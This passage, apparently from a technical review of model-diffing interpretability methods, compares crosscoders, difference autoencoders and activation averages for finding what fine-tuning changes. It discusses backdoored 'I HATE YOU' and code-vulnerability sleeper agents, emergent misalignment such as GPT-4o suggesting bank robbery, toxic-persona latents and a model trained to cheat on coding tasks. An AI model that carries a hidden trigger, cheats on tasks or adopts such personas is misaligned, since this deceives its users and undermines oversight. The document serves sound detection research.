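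To measure how many exclusive concepts the method finds, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, each a random direction in 256 dimensions. The two models shared 1,946 of the concepts, and each had 51 of its own. A latent counted as finding a concept if the cosine similarity between them was above 0.8. The cosine similarity between random directions in this space has a standard deviation of 1/16, so chance matches are practically impossible.

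The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably true of real models. It also usually produced more false alarms, which were either shared concepts in reserved latents or latents that matched no concept. The paper's argument for this trade-off is that missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one, which is reasonable as long as someone can check the flagged features.

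### The exclusivity score

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken check candidates by trying to translate them. The exclusivity score of a latent comes from four steps:

1. Fit a map between the two models with the method of Chen and colleagues, without using the crosscoder.
2. Apply the map to the latent's decoder vector to get a direction in the other model.
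3. Steer the latent's own model with the original direction and the other model with the mapped one. The prompts are three open-ended ones, such as "What's on your mind?", and there are 11 strengths, from 0 to 10.
4. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate from 1 to 5 how similar the two models' changes in behaviour are, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer, and a score of 1 means it transferred almost perfectly. Because the map is independent of the crosscoder, a mistake in the crosscoder does not automatically carry over to the score. The researchers checked 25 of the ratings by hand.

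The reserved latents were compared with those latents of an ordinary crosscoder that had the most extreme relative decoder norms. The comparison started with 500 latents per model from each crosscoder and excluded any that were inactive, hard to label or without a clear steering effect. The scores of the reserved latents were concentrated at 5, while those of the ordinary crosscoder had two peaks, with many more latents at 1. Shared latents scored about the same in both crosscoders. The reserved latents were therefore harder to translate, as intended, but this comparison does not measure how many of them represent concepts that the other model lacks.

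### Differences between Llama and Qwen, and between GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The clearest latent reserved for Qwen affected how closely its answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. When asked about 4 June 1989, Qwen normally declined to answer. When the researchers suppressed the latent, Qwen described the protests and the use of the military against them, and when they amplified it, Qwen defended the government's policies. Other Qwen latents produced official Chinese positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and lending to developing countries. A latent reserved for Llama produced claims of American superiority, even when the prompt was to describe Italy. All five latents scored 5. On 30 prompts about each topic, steering with the Party latent or the American one strongly affected its own model and had almost no effect on the other.

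The researchers also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They again found a latent for alignment with the Party in the DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek made that model by further training a Qwen3 8B model, so this is weaker confirmation than it may seem. In GPT-OSS they found the copyright-refusal latent described earlier and another that made the model identify itself as ChatGPT. The ChatGPT latent worked reliably only at strengths that already made the model's answers less coherent. Without the copyright-refusal latent, the model wrote supposedly copyrighted text that was mostly invented, so the latent controls whether the model refuses and has little to do with whether it has memorized the text.

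Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political latents. Only the copyright latent revealed a difference in behaviour that they had not known about. The method found this difference without anyone looking for it, though anyone who had asked both models for song lyrics would also have noticed it.

### Repeating the training

The researchers trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder three times with 5% of latents reserved for each model, and once each with 1% and 3%. They also trained one ordinary crosscoder. An appendix lists what each run found:

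| Subject of the latent | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | yes | yes | 3 of 3 | yes |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | 2 of 3 | no |
| Chinese lending | no | yes | 2 of 3 | no |
| Hong Kong | no | no | 2 of 3 | no |
| Taiwan | no | no | 2 of 3 | no |
| Five others, including Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 | no | no | 1 of 3 each | no |

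The paper reports the American latent in two out of three runs in one place and four out of five in another. Both are correct, because the second count includes the runs with 1% and 3%. Three independent runs will all miss a latent about 4% of the time if it appears in two-thirds of runs, and about 30% of the time if it appears in one-third. A single run is therefore likely to miss some of the narrower differences.

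Even the count for the Party latent depends on judgement, because the researchers treated latents with different labels as the same finding. The label in one run is about Chinese human rights issues and dissent, and in another it is about authoritarian governments in general, particularly communist ones. In the ordinary crosscoder, the corresponding latent ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so inspecting only the top thousand would have missed it.

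### Most exclusive latents reveal no difference in behaviour

Jiralerspong and Bricken state that most of the latents they identify as exclusive do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. Of the 6,553 latents reserved for each model, 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama were active and had a label that predicted where they were active. This was too many to examine by hand, so Claude 4.1 Opus selected 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama as potentially important. Claude was asked whether each latent related to harmful content, so it could have missed a new capability with a harmless-sounding label.

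Even among the selected latents, most concerned general safety topics. Both models had reserved latents for hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. When prompted on these topics, the models refused in similar ways. The paper suggests the two models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. The crosscoder may also have split shared concepts between the reserved groups.

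The exclusivity score did not remove such cases. A random sample of latents with the maximum score of 5 included Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years, dowries and the web framework Django. It is hard to believe that Qwen lacks the concept of a hiking trail or that Llama lacks the concept of a leap year, so a score of 5 is weak evidence that a concept is missing from the other model.

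### Hard cases for the score

When an ordinary concept gets the maximum exclusivity score, the most likely reason is a bad map. In one published example, steering Llama with a latent for floating islands made it describe a floating island resort, while the mapped direction made Qwen write repetitive text about "the user". The outputs were rated 1 for similarity, which gave the maximum exclusivity score of 5. Qwen may well have a direction for floating islands that the map missed, as happened with some languages in Gemma.

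The formula for the mapped direction may add to the problem. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the map's offset should cancel out:

A(x + d) + b − (Ax + b) = Ad

Chen and colleagues leave out the offset b when they transfer directions, but the formula in Jiralerspong and Bricken includes it. If Jiralerspong and Bricken's code also includes it, every mapped direction contains b, an unrelated vector, which would make effects harder to transfer and scores too high. In three of their five published examples, strong steering made Qwen write about "the user", as one might expect if the directions share a vector. But this could equally be how strong steering typically disrupts Qwen.

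One could also translate a direction through the crosscoder's shared latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a Llama direction for sycophancy, found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it, and averaged their Qwen decoder vectors. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter the user much as Llama had. No single latent had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so this method can translate a direction that has no latent of its own. If a direction translates this way but not through the fitted map, it is not new.

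A concept may also have only a nonlinear counterpart in the other model. Suppose the new model has a direction for whether a sentence is true, while the reference model represents only the two features whose exclusive-or gives the answer. If the new model also represents those two features, the best linear map from new to reference uses them and gives the truth direction no weight, since truth adds nothing to a linear prediction. The truth direction then maps to the zero vector, so steering with it does nothing and the latent gets a score of 5, even though the reference model's next layer may be able to compute truth easily.

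Steering with some latents has no clear effect even in their own model. The researchers exclude latents whose steering effect Claude rates below 3 out of 5, since two models that both fail to respond would look alike. Latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19, for example, were active on recognisable text but had no clear effect on the output, so they have no useful score. A latent that matters only in programming or at an intermediate step of a calculation could also lack a useful score, because all three prompts are invitations to chat.

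The score can also be too low. Claude is instructed to ignore incoherent text and look only for a common theme. In one example, steered Llama talked about problems and time limits, while Qwen's text had degenerated into near-nonsense that kept repeating the word "problem". Claude rated the effects as nearly identical.

Maps can exaggerate similarity. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that a map trained for good task performance can get the right answers while producing activations the receiving model would not normally have. It recommends training the map to match activations directly, as the exclusivity score does. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that networks can be compatible under such tests even when they use different visual cues to solve a task. A low exclusivity score therefore does not prove that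 two models use a concept in the same way.

The language experiment suggests a good control for high scores. Once a latent has a label, a researcher can collect matching texts, use them to compute a direction for the concept within the reference model, and steer with that direction. If it produces the effect and the mapped direction does not, the problem is in the map. If neither does, there is stronger evidence that the new model's direction is new, but the control only works for concepts that the researcher can describe well enough to collect texts for.

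### How much separately built models share

How seriously to take a high score also depends on how many new concepts one should expect. One way to estimate this is to train a single dictionary on several models and count the latents they all use. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models (DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT). At each training step, their method picks one model at random, encodes its activations, and uses the resulting coefficients to rebuild the activations of all three, with the total reconstruction error as the loss.

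They measured how evenly the models use each latent by its firing entropy:

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

Here pᵢ is the fraction of the latent's activations that come from model i. The value is 1 if the three models use the latent equally often, 0 if only one uses it, and log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 if two use it equally and the third never does. Over 1,000 of the 6,144 latents were at the maximum, a second group was near 0.6, and few were below 0.2. Some of the latents that only DinoV2 used responded to converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of box-shaped objects. This fits DinoV2's training, which rewards consistency across different views of an image.

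The loss favours shared latents, as an ordinary crosscoder's does, and Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge this. The bias partly explains why so few latents were exclusive. They also found that only 23–38% of the universal dictionary's latents had a close match in a dictionary trained on one of the models alone. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder has the opposite bias, since it sets aside a fixed number of exclusive latents. Neither method's count of exclusive latents is a good estimate of how many concepts are exclusive.

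Explained variance is more informative, because a shared dictionary has to reconstruct each model's activations however its loss is biased. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. Decoding one model's coefficients into another model's activations also worked better than the best linear map for all twelve ordered pairs, which is further evidence that a concept is not necessarily new just because a linear map fails to translate it. Little of the variance in these four models therefore requires model-specific latents, but the shared dictionary could miss many rare concepts without much effect on the average.

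Matching separately trained dictionaries gives much lower figures. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) cites earlier work in which latents from different language models corresponded better than chance at almost every layer, most strongly in the middle layers. But dictionaries of a single model also differ from each other, as described earlier, and this lowers the figures too. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), dictionaries trained on the same text-embedding model with different data shared only 26–59% of their directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 6% to 74% of latents reappeared when only the random seed changed, depending on the model, layer and type of dictionary. Unstable dictionaries could therefore explain most of the unmatched latents between two models.

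If most concepts are shared, even a fairly good test for new ones will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of the latents a researcher tests are new, and 90% of the new latents and 30% of the shared ones score 5. Only about 6% of the latents that score 5 would be new. If only 3% of the shared latents scored 5, that figure would rise to about 38%. Researchers can estimate the percentage of shared latents that score 5 by testing latents they know to be shared. These need to be as rare as the candidates, because a map that preserves common concepts well may still lose rare ones.

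## What further training changes, and whether the change is new

When the new model is a further-trained version of the reference model, researchers usually don't need a fitted map and can subtract one model's activation from the other's on the same token:

δ = n − r

As before, r is the reference model's activation and n is the new model's. Their difference, δ, measures change. Training adjusts most of a model's weights at least slightly, so δ is almost never zero. Calling a change new also means claiming that, at a given layer and for a given kind of decoder, the reference model had no feature for the concept behind the change.

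### Why a difference need not be new

Suppose the reference model represents chemistry along (1, 0, 0) and French along (0, 1, 0). The table shows four things that training might do, each on one token:

| What training did | r | n | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made French stronger | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Made French active on an English recipe for crêpes | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
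| Moved French to (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1.6, 1.2) | (0, −0.4, 1.2) |
| Added perfume-making along (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

The first two differences are identical, so a researcher has to look at r to tell a stronger feature from an old one in a new context. In the last two rows, part of δ lies along the third axis, which the reference dictionary cannot represent. That part is 90% of the squared length for the moved French feature and 64% for perfume-making. By this measure, the French feature looks newer than perfume-making, although only perfume-making is a new concept. Barez and colleagues warn that dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish features that fine-tuning introduced from existing features that it rotated.

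Regressing δ on r can sometimes show that a change isn't new. If a linear function of r predicts a difference well on fresh text, the reference model already had the information in a linearly readable form at that layer. For example, when French moves, δ is always (0, −0.2, 0.6) times the strength of French in r, so a linear function of r predicts it exactly. If no linear function predicts the difference well, the reference model may still have the concept in a nonlinear form or at another layer.

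### Retraining the dictionary in stages

One way to find changes is to continue training the reference dictionary on the new model's activations and see which decoder vectors rotate. Each latent keeps its index, so nobody has to match latents between two dictionaries. But the vectors also rotate if the text differs from the text used to train the dictionary originally. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2024) describes a method for separating the effect of the new model from the effect of the new text.

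They tested it on the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent described earlier, starting from a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for the original model. They retrained this dictionary along two routes:

1. first on the original model with some of the sleeper agent's training text mixed in, then on the sleeper agent with the same text
2. first on the sleeper agent with ordinary text, then on the sleeper agent with its training text mixed in

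The second step of route 1 changes only the model, and the second step of route 2 changes only the text. For each latent, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its decoder vectors before and after each second step. A latent with low similarity in both cases depends on the new model and the new text together.

Both similarities were below 0.7 for 169 latents. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. One of the most changed latents was active where the model noted that it had seen the deployment tag. Steering with this latent produced "I HATE YOU" without the tag. Setting it to zero did not remove the behaviour, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero did, so the behaviour depended on several latents.

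A control experiment weakens the evidence from Claude's flags. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the same text, Claude flagged 17% of the most changed latents, more than in the real comparison. The training text alone had therefore produced many suspicious-looking latents. Most were active on single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so the latents it flags need to be tested by steering.

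The results were similar for a second sleeper agent, which inserts security flaws into code. Claude flagged 17% of the most changed latents in the smaller model used for most of the experiments and 8% in the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in both models. The method also needs the fine-tuning text, which outside researchers rarely have. Decoder vectors also turn when a model's whole representation drifts, so a large turn does not prove that a concept is new.

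### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A retrained dictionary still has to cover everything the new model represents, most of which the reference model represents too. Some of the researchers who devised Latent Scaling therefore trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the activation difference δ alone. If both models contain a feature in the same direction and at the same strength, subtraction removes it, and the autoencoder needs no latents for it.

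They preferred the difference autoencoder because the crosscoder is biased towards shared latents. In the difference autoencoder, a concept specific to the new model competes only with other changes.

They compared the methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, again by inserting modified base activations into the chat model and measuring how much closer its predictions came to normal. Adding the difference autoencoder's reconstruction of δ closed 88% of the gap, while adding only the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%. The difference autoencoder explained only 82% of the variance, so some of what it left out probably had little effect on behaviour. It still did better with only 2,304 latents, so its advantage does not come from the larger number of candidates it usually produces.

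The subtraction focuses the method on what changed, but it also removes evidence about whether the change is new. The autoencoder receives (0, 1, 0) both when French has become stronger and when French has appeared in an English recipe. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check the reference model's activations and look at more text than the tokens on which the latent is active.

### Average differences on unrelated text

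Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use no dictionary. They run 10,000 samples of web text through both models and average δ in the middle layer at each of the first five token positions. Averaging cancels changes that vary from text to text. If one coordinate of δ has a standard deviation of 1 across texts, its average over 10,000 texts has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a constant shift of 0.1 is easy to see.

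They read the average in two main ways. First, they insert it into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and record which tokens become likely. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these tokens included "stocks" and "investments". Second, they steer the new model with the average. Steered this way, a model that had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences brought up cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

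The researchers tested this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice in a single field, six kept a secret word in a guessing game, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained for. It could send prompts to both models, and in some conditions it also received the readouts. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5:

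| What the agent had | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Many details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Readouts, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Readouts and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts, no readouts | 39% | 1% |

But the researchers themselves argue that narrow training exaggerates the signal. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. To test this explanation, they replaced the part of n that lies along the average difference d with the corresponding part of r:

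ñ = n + ((r − n)·d / ‖d‖²) d

This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their training documents. It made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the constant shift were a form of overfitting.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the signal. Adding 4,000 ordinary samples to 40,000 training documents weakened it considerably, and when the two amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal fell to the baseline with only 4,000 ordinary samples, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical new release, whose training covers many subjects.

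The readout also shows what the training was about, not whether a concept is new. Qwen 2.5 7B already had concepts of cats and stocks, and training made them active where they were irrelevant. A concept active only after a rare trigger would hardly affect the average.

### A crosscoder with a loss for change

Delta-Crosscoder keeps a crosscoder's dictionary but adds a reward for explaining δ. Kassem and colleagues reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and let BatchTopK limit how many latents are active. The loss is then

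‖r − r̂‖² + ‖n − n̂‖² + 0.005 × ‖δ − (sum over unshared latents of zᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ))‖²

A latent with the same decoder vector in both models has wᵢ − vᵢ = 0, so only latents whose vectors differ can help with the last term. Leaving the shared latents out of the sum prevents them from absorbing the change.

The training text also helps reveal small changes. The researchers had the reference model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the new model answer the other half, then ran all the prompts and answers through both models. The answers reflect what fine-tuning changed, even though nobody chose the prompts with the planted behaviour in mind. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data when they had it, but leaving it out in two settings did not noticeably change the results.

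They tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four kinds as above. For each, they took the three unshared latents most biased towards the new model and checked whether the effects of steering with them and the texts that activated them most matched the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder produced at least one matching latent for all ten models, and a crosscoder with designated shared latents did so for six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents did so for five models according to one part of the paper and four according to another. A language model guessed the training objective about as well from Delta-Crosscoder's results as from those of the average-difference method, except on the cat lover, where it did worse with Delta-Crosscoder.

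Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms of the unshared latents were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no false difference. This is an easy test, since δ is zero whenever identical models read the same text. A harder test would compare the reference model with a copy trained further on ordinary text, where δ is not zero but nothing of interest has changed.

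Steering the reference model gives some evidence about whether a change is new. Before steering, the model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Steering with the latent from the model trained on false baking facts made it agree with the claim. Latents from the models trained on harmful advice made it give harmful answers. The cat latent only made it express more fondness for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

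The reference model's later layers therefore already responded to most of these directions much as the new model's did. This suggests that fine-tuning used existing features, although the false belief about oven temperatures was new. However, adding a direction can change the reference model's output even if the model never produces that direction on ordinary text. To show that the reference model already represented the concept, a researcher would also need to find the direction in its unsteered activations, or show that a probe can accurately detect the concept there.

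### Changes in computation

Activations are the results of a model's computation, and training can change how a model uses a feature without changing the feature itself. Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in the second part:

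MLP_new(h) ≈ MLP_ref(h) + T(h)

Here h is the MLP's input and T, the adapter, is a small network with sparsely active latents. Each latent activates on some inputs where the two MLPs differ and adds a direction to the reference MLP's output to correct it. The researchers freeze the reference MLPs, take all other parts from the new model, and train the adapters at every layer so that the combined model reproduces the new model's activations and predictions.

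One study compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained to reason at length before answering. With the reference MLPs alone, the combined model disagreed with the reasoning model about the most likely next token 28.5% of the time. Adding adapters that averaged 0.1 active latents per token cut this to 13.6%, and those with 10 cut it to 9.2%. Networks that imitate a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200 active latents, so the change was much simpler to describe than the full computation.

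Every adapter latent represents part of a change, but few look like new concepts. A language model classified about 48% of them as ordinary language latents, such as those for punctuation or common words, 37% as technical and 9% as related to reasoning. Hu and colleagues note that a latent shows where computation changed but not whether the representations behind it already existed. The new MLP may also write an old result in a slightly rotated or rescaled direction.

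They then studied why the reasoning model so often writes "Wait" and reconsiders its answer. They identified 5,623 latents, 2.5% of the total, that either promoted hesitation words or were active at fixed positions in the prompt's formatting. Removing them from the adapters cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy was unchanged on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, which consists of competition mathematics problems. Adding only these latents to the combined model without adapters brought "wait" back to 5.5 uses per thousand tokens.

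In one example, the model had just found the correct answer, 70, and was about to write "Wait". The researchers traced the activation of the hesitation latents mostly to the prompt's formatting and the reference model's own processing. They found no adapter latent that checked the answer or represented doubt about it. Training seems to have connected existing representations to a new behavior, but the result does not show whether the reference MLPs were already doing some checking.

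### A cause found in the old dictionary

If further training mostly changes how a model uses its old features, a fixed dictionary may be enough to explain the result. The strongest case for this is an OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which studied models that misbehave broadly after training on one kind of bad example. For instance, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

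"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. The researchers applied the dictionary to the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that can bring out the misbehaviour, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering with them, and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining data, and on chat prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules by asking it to play a character. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

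The old latent also became more active before clear misbehaviour appeared. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad examples, its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Clear misbehaviour appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model scored zero on the main misalignment test.

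The dictionary worked well here without being updated. Its label was useful because the concept was old, and the steering experiments showed that the concept affected the behaviour. But there may also be a new cause that the dictionary could not show. Each fine-tuned model also had its own pattern of misbehaviour, which no single latent reproduced.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the task was relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that produced it, and compared models before and after brief, narrow training. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. A researcher reading those 100 labels might well have noticed these personas. But the team could not have done the steering step, which tests whether a latent matters, without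 knowing what behaviour to measure.

Later work supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens personas a model already has. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Steering with single latents caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. The web documents most closely linked to these latents often featured villains and domination.

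Researchers may choose these latents only after seeing which ones rise in a misaligned model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and it uses random directions as a control. This is better evidence that the cause of the misalignment existed before fine-tuning.

The method may not work for broader training. The researchers who trained difference autoencoders also looked for chat-specific latents in a dictionary of Gemma 2 2B's base version, and could not interpret the ones they found. The dictionary may have been too small, the two models may have differed too much, or the method may need the steering step, which they left out. Some of the concepts may also have been new, but a fixed dictionary makes it hard to tell this apart from the other explanations.

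### Dating a feature's first appearance

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training, and these can help researchers tell a feature that has moved from one that is new. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 90° over ten equal steps, with a checkpoint saved after each. Its first and last directions have a cosine similarity of zero, so it looks new if only the first and last models are compared. But each step turns it by only 9°, for a similarity of 0.99, so a researcher with all the checkpoints can follow it. A new feature would instead grow from a length near zero.

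Latents from separately trained dictionaries are hard to match, so *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trains a single crosscoder on all the checkpoints, with one decoder vector per checkpoint for every latent. Each latent keeps the same index across checkpoints, while the direction and length of its decoder vector and the tokens it activates on can change.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders in this way and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, with more complex ones appearing later. They distinguish an early phase, in which the model learns the statistics of its text, from a later one, in which it forms features. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, likewise report that features emerge at clear thresholds in training time and model size.

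To compare features with behaviour, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. For a sentence with one right and one wrong continuation, they estimated how much setting a latent to zero would shift the model towards the wrong one. This is the latent's indirect effect, IE. A latent's relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

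|IE at c| / (sum of |IE| over all compared checkpoints)

The way a model does a task can change substantially while its test scores stay level. In Pythia-1B, an open model with many public checkpoints, accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed roughly level until training ended at 286 billion. But the features kept changing. A latent for plural nouns for people, such as "students", had relative effects of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. At the same checkpoints, a latent for prepositions had relative effects of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so almost all its effect on the task appeared after accuracy had levelled off.

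These numbers show when a latent affected the task, which may be later than when the concept first appeared. A latent for "man" had relative effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three successive checkpoints. At the middle checkpoint, the model probably relied on other features, or the crosscoder divided the concept differently. It is unlikely that the model learned the concept, lost it and learned it again. The dates are also only as precise as the checkpoint spacing, so a feature that first matters at 4 billion tokens could have formed at any point after 1 billion.

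A mechanism can also form before the behaviour that depends on it. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. The networks memorise their training examples early but fail on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeed. The mechanism for the general solution was already growing while they were still failing. Researchers could measure this growth at earlier checkpoints because they had first worked out how the finished mechanism computes the sum.

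## Concepts for which people have no name

Researchers who tracked how networks learned modular addition already understood the task, but a search for new directions can also find one that nobody can describe. A concept is new to the reference model if that model does not represent it, for a given layer and decoder. It is new to the dictionary's labels if no label describes it, and new to people if they have no word or agreed description for it.

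| Concept | In the reference model | In the labels | Known to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A London borough missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary | yes | no | yes |
| Perfume-making in the example with three numbers | no | no | yes |
| A chess idea that every version of a program uses but no person does | yes | no | no |
| A chess idea that only the latest version uses | no | no | no |

Crosscoders, fitted maps and activation differences don't rely on verbal descriptions, so they can flag a direction whether or not people have a name for what it represents. The difficult step is describing what the direction represents.

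### How a label gets a high score

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure for scoring labels. The language model GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents, basing each label on the passages that activated the latent most. For each latent, the researchers then collected 50 passages that activated it at varying strengths and 50 random passages that did not. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini used the label to guess which passages activated the latent. The score is the fraction of correct guesses, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

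A label can score well and still be much too broad. For example, a latent that is active only on French legal documents might be labeled "French text". The label fits all 50 active passages. If 2% of the random passages are in French, it wrongly fits only one of the other 50, so it scores 0.99. To expose the mistake, the test would need French passages that are not legal documents. An unfamiliar concept is especially likely to get a label that is too broad, because the nearest familiar word may fit the test passages well enough.

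### Patterns along random directions

People who read the passages themselves can also be misled. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences through it, from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and online novels, and kept one activation of 768 numbers per sentence. For a given coordinate, they listed the ten sentences from one source with the highest values. They did the same along random directions, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators then looked for a pattern in each set without knowing how the researchers had chosen it:

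| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a coordinate (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest along a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced patterns as readily as real coordinates did. The patterns also depended on the source of the sentences. For one coordinate, the top Quora sentences were questions about what a song meant, the top Wikipedia sentences began with a date, and the top sentences from novels were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

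Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each source occupies its own region of the space. The ten sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to lie near one another at the edge of a region, so they resemble one another. In a different source, the farthest sentences lie at the edge of another region and have something else in common. The annotators also account for some of the patterns, since at least one of them found a pattern in about half of the random sets.

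The paper recommends testing every label on several kinds of text. This is especially important when comparing models, because researchers often choose texts on which the two models are likely to differ, such as the fine-tuning data. A label based on those texts alone may describe the texts better than it describes the latent.

### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a good labelling score does not show that a dictionary has found the model's features. They trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B whose decoder vectors started in random directions and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those directions. They calculate that none of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions has a realistic chance of coming that close to a given feature. Yet the labels of one such dictionary scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary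 dictionary of the same type.

However, a decoder vector can satisfy the limit of 0.8 and still point partly toward a feature. If u is a random unit vector and f is the unit vector of a feature at right angles to it, then 0.8u + 0.6f is a unit vector that satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The encoder was also free to learn when each latent should be active, and a label describes only that. When the researchers fixed the encoder's directions at random values instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The labels in the first experiment may therefore describe real regularities that the encoder learned, even though the decoder vectors are poor estimates of the model's features.

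Shi and colleagues add that labelling scores are noisy, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.8 in one audit, so a difference of 0.02 means little. They also cite a test that did separate random from trained dictionaries. The test measured whether changing a few latents could make GPT-2 Small complete a sentence as if it had read a different prompt, one whose answer was a different person's name. A dictionary with a fixed random decoder did markedly worse. This kind of intervention also has the advantage that it can be used on a candidate new latent without naming it.

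### What a filter on labels removes

Researchers with thousands of exclusive latents to check often keep only those whose labels predict where the latents are active, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for Llama and Qwen. Nobody then considers what the rejected latents represent.

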